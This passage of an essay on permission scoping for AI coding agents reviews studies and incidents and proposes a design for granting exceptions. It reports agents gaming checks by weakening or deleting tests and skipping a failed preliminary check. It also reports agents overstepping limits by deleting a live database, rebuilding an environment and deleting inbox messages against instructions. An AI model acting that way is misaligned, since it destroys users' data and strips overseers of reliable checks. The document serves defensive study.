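The checkers' failures are understandable, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting someone else's.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On those actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the jobs with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. They also did the work better, with Claude Code leaving everything in the correct final state in 94% of its jobs, up from 25%.

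The researchers took each sentence from the answer key, so these results show what a complete and correct statement of scope can do. Real users will forget things, and a scope set by software will sometimes be too narrow. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), two automatic methods removed a permission the agent needed in 11% and 21% of tasks.

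A clear rule also has to determine whether an action is approved. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run where the scope was stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk. It approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible, and so in effect granted deviations that nobody had authorised it to grant.

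A command that is within scope can still have effects that are not. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to update a database with a particular command. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three of the database's tables. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. This took about three seconds per decision, no longer than the same approver took without the report. A person could use the same report, much as they use a diff.

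### Agents that write their own exceptions

An agent told to make a check pass can fix the code, but it can also suppress the warning, weaken the test or delete the test. If it uses one of these workarounds, the agent grants itself an exception to a rule it is supposed to follow. It usually has no reason to record the exception, because the check now passes.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues measured this behavior in 2025 with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing a test. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. GPT-5 is an old model and the tasks were artificial, so the figure is a poor guide to how often current agents do this in ordinary work.

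Anthropic's log of its own incidents describes an agent whose command to release new software failed a preliminary check. The agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, and to stop agents from disabling logging or changing their own permission settings.

Suppression comments and tests are normally in project files, which Anthropic's auto mode lets an agent edit without review. Anthropic's reason is that people can see the edits later in version history, but that depends on somebody looking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write, and 38% relied on automated tests when reviewing it. If the agent has weakened a test, those developers lose the check they were using instead of reading the code.

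A tool can detect such changes without judging the agent's motives. *Assay* (2026) describes a system that records how many tests ran when somebody last accepted the work. In one trial, a scripted program broke the code, replaced the failing test with an empty one and got approval from a reviewer who didn't look. The system still rejected the work, because fewer tests had run and no person had agreed to remove one. It gave the intended answer in all 12 trials, but its designers wrote the trials and used no real agents, so this shows only that the mechanism works as planned.

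A team could apply the same idea to suppressions by making the build fail until a person approves any that an agent adds. It is better to ask for approval only when a change removes a test, loosens what a test checks or hides a warning, because asking about every edit to a test file would bring back the fatigue problem.

### The Replit and Amazon incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and would add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

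Lemkin's rule was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access needed to break it. Yan recounts a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting and it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway. Replit's remedy was the right kind because it took away the access. A deny rule on the live database would also have worked, if the agent couldn't edit the rule.

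Amazon's case involved a person's permissions. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs failed for 13 hours in one region of China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. The newspaper also reported that the changes went ahead without the second person's approval they normally needed.

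Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It said the cause was a misconfigured access role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and that the same mistake could have happened with any tool. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Both accounts can be true. The engineer's permissions were too broad, and the agent could use all of them. An experienced engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a live environment, so access that was tolerable for a careful person may be too broad for an agent acting for that person. Amazon's remedy also suggests that a prompt to the engineer was not enough, since the same person who started the job would have answered it.

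### A sound exception for an agent

Suppose the maker of the motor controller uses a coding agent, and a deny rule keeps the agent out of the folder that holds the hardware drivers. The chip's supplier has released a tested function for starting the timer. To use it, the agent has to change one file in the locked folder. A sound exception might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Agents may not write to the drivers folder |
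| Permitted action | Edit the timer file, on a separate copy of the code |
| Still forbidden | Other driver files, tests, suppressions, permission settings and the network |
| Reason | Replace the old timer code with the supplier's function |
| Approver | The senior driver engineer, by name, who is not responsible for the release date |
| Precaution | The engineer reads the diff and runs the timer tests before the change joins the main code |
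| End | When the agent submits the change, after 20 edits or after two hours, whichever comes first |
| Log | The request, the approval, every edit and the time the exception ended |
| The agent's powers | It may ask for an exception, but not grant, widen, extend or pass one on |

The exception limits the number of edits because a time limit that would be strict for a person is loose for an agent. At ten edits a minute, an agent could make 1,200 in two hours. If the exception ends before the agent finishes, the unfinished change stays on the separate copy, where it does no harm, and the agent has to submit a new request.

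The permission program should enforce every limit in the table and keep the log where the agent can't write to it. It is still worth repeating the limits in the agent's instructions, because the agents that Yang and colleagues tested stayed within a scope once they knew it. The agent can draft the reason for the request, but the engineer should check it against the code and the supplier's documents, because an agent can easily write a fluent explanation that is wrong.

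The ban on transferring exceptions matters when one agent delegates work to others. Anthropic points out that the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as though they came from the user, so every task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks work when one agent hands it to another. For the timer file, the simplest rule is to limit the exception to a single session and let no other agent use it.

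Codex already has a feature with some of these properties. If its automatic reviewer blocks an action, the user can override the block, but OpenAI limits the override to that exact action and a single retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse again if the employer's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of block. The feature lacks an independent approver, since the user who wants the job finished grants the override. That is acceptable for a small change on the developer's own computer, but changes to a live database or a motor's driver code should need a second person's approval.

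Most of an agent's actions don't need a full record, only those that a rule blocks outright. If people had to fill out a form for every action, they would soon go back to bypassPermissions. If the same request keeps coming back, the team can write a permit with conditions that the permission program checks each time. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. The program therefore shouldn't turn ten approvals into a standing rule by itself. The driver engineer should decide whether to create the rule after looking at what the ten approved actions did.
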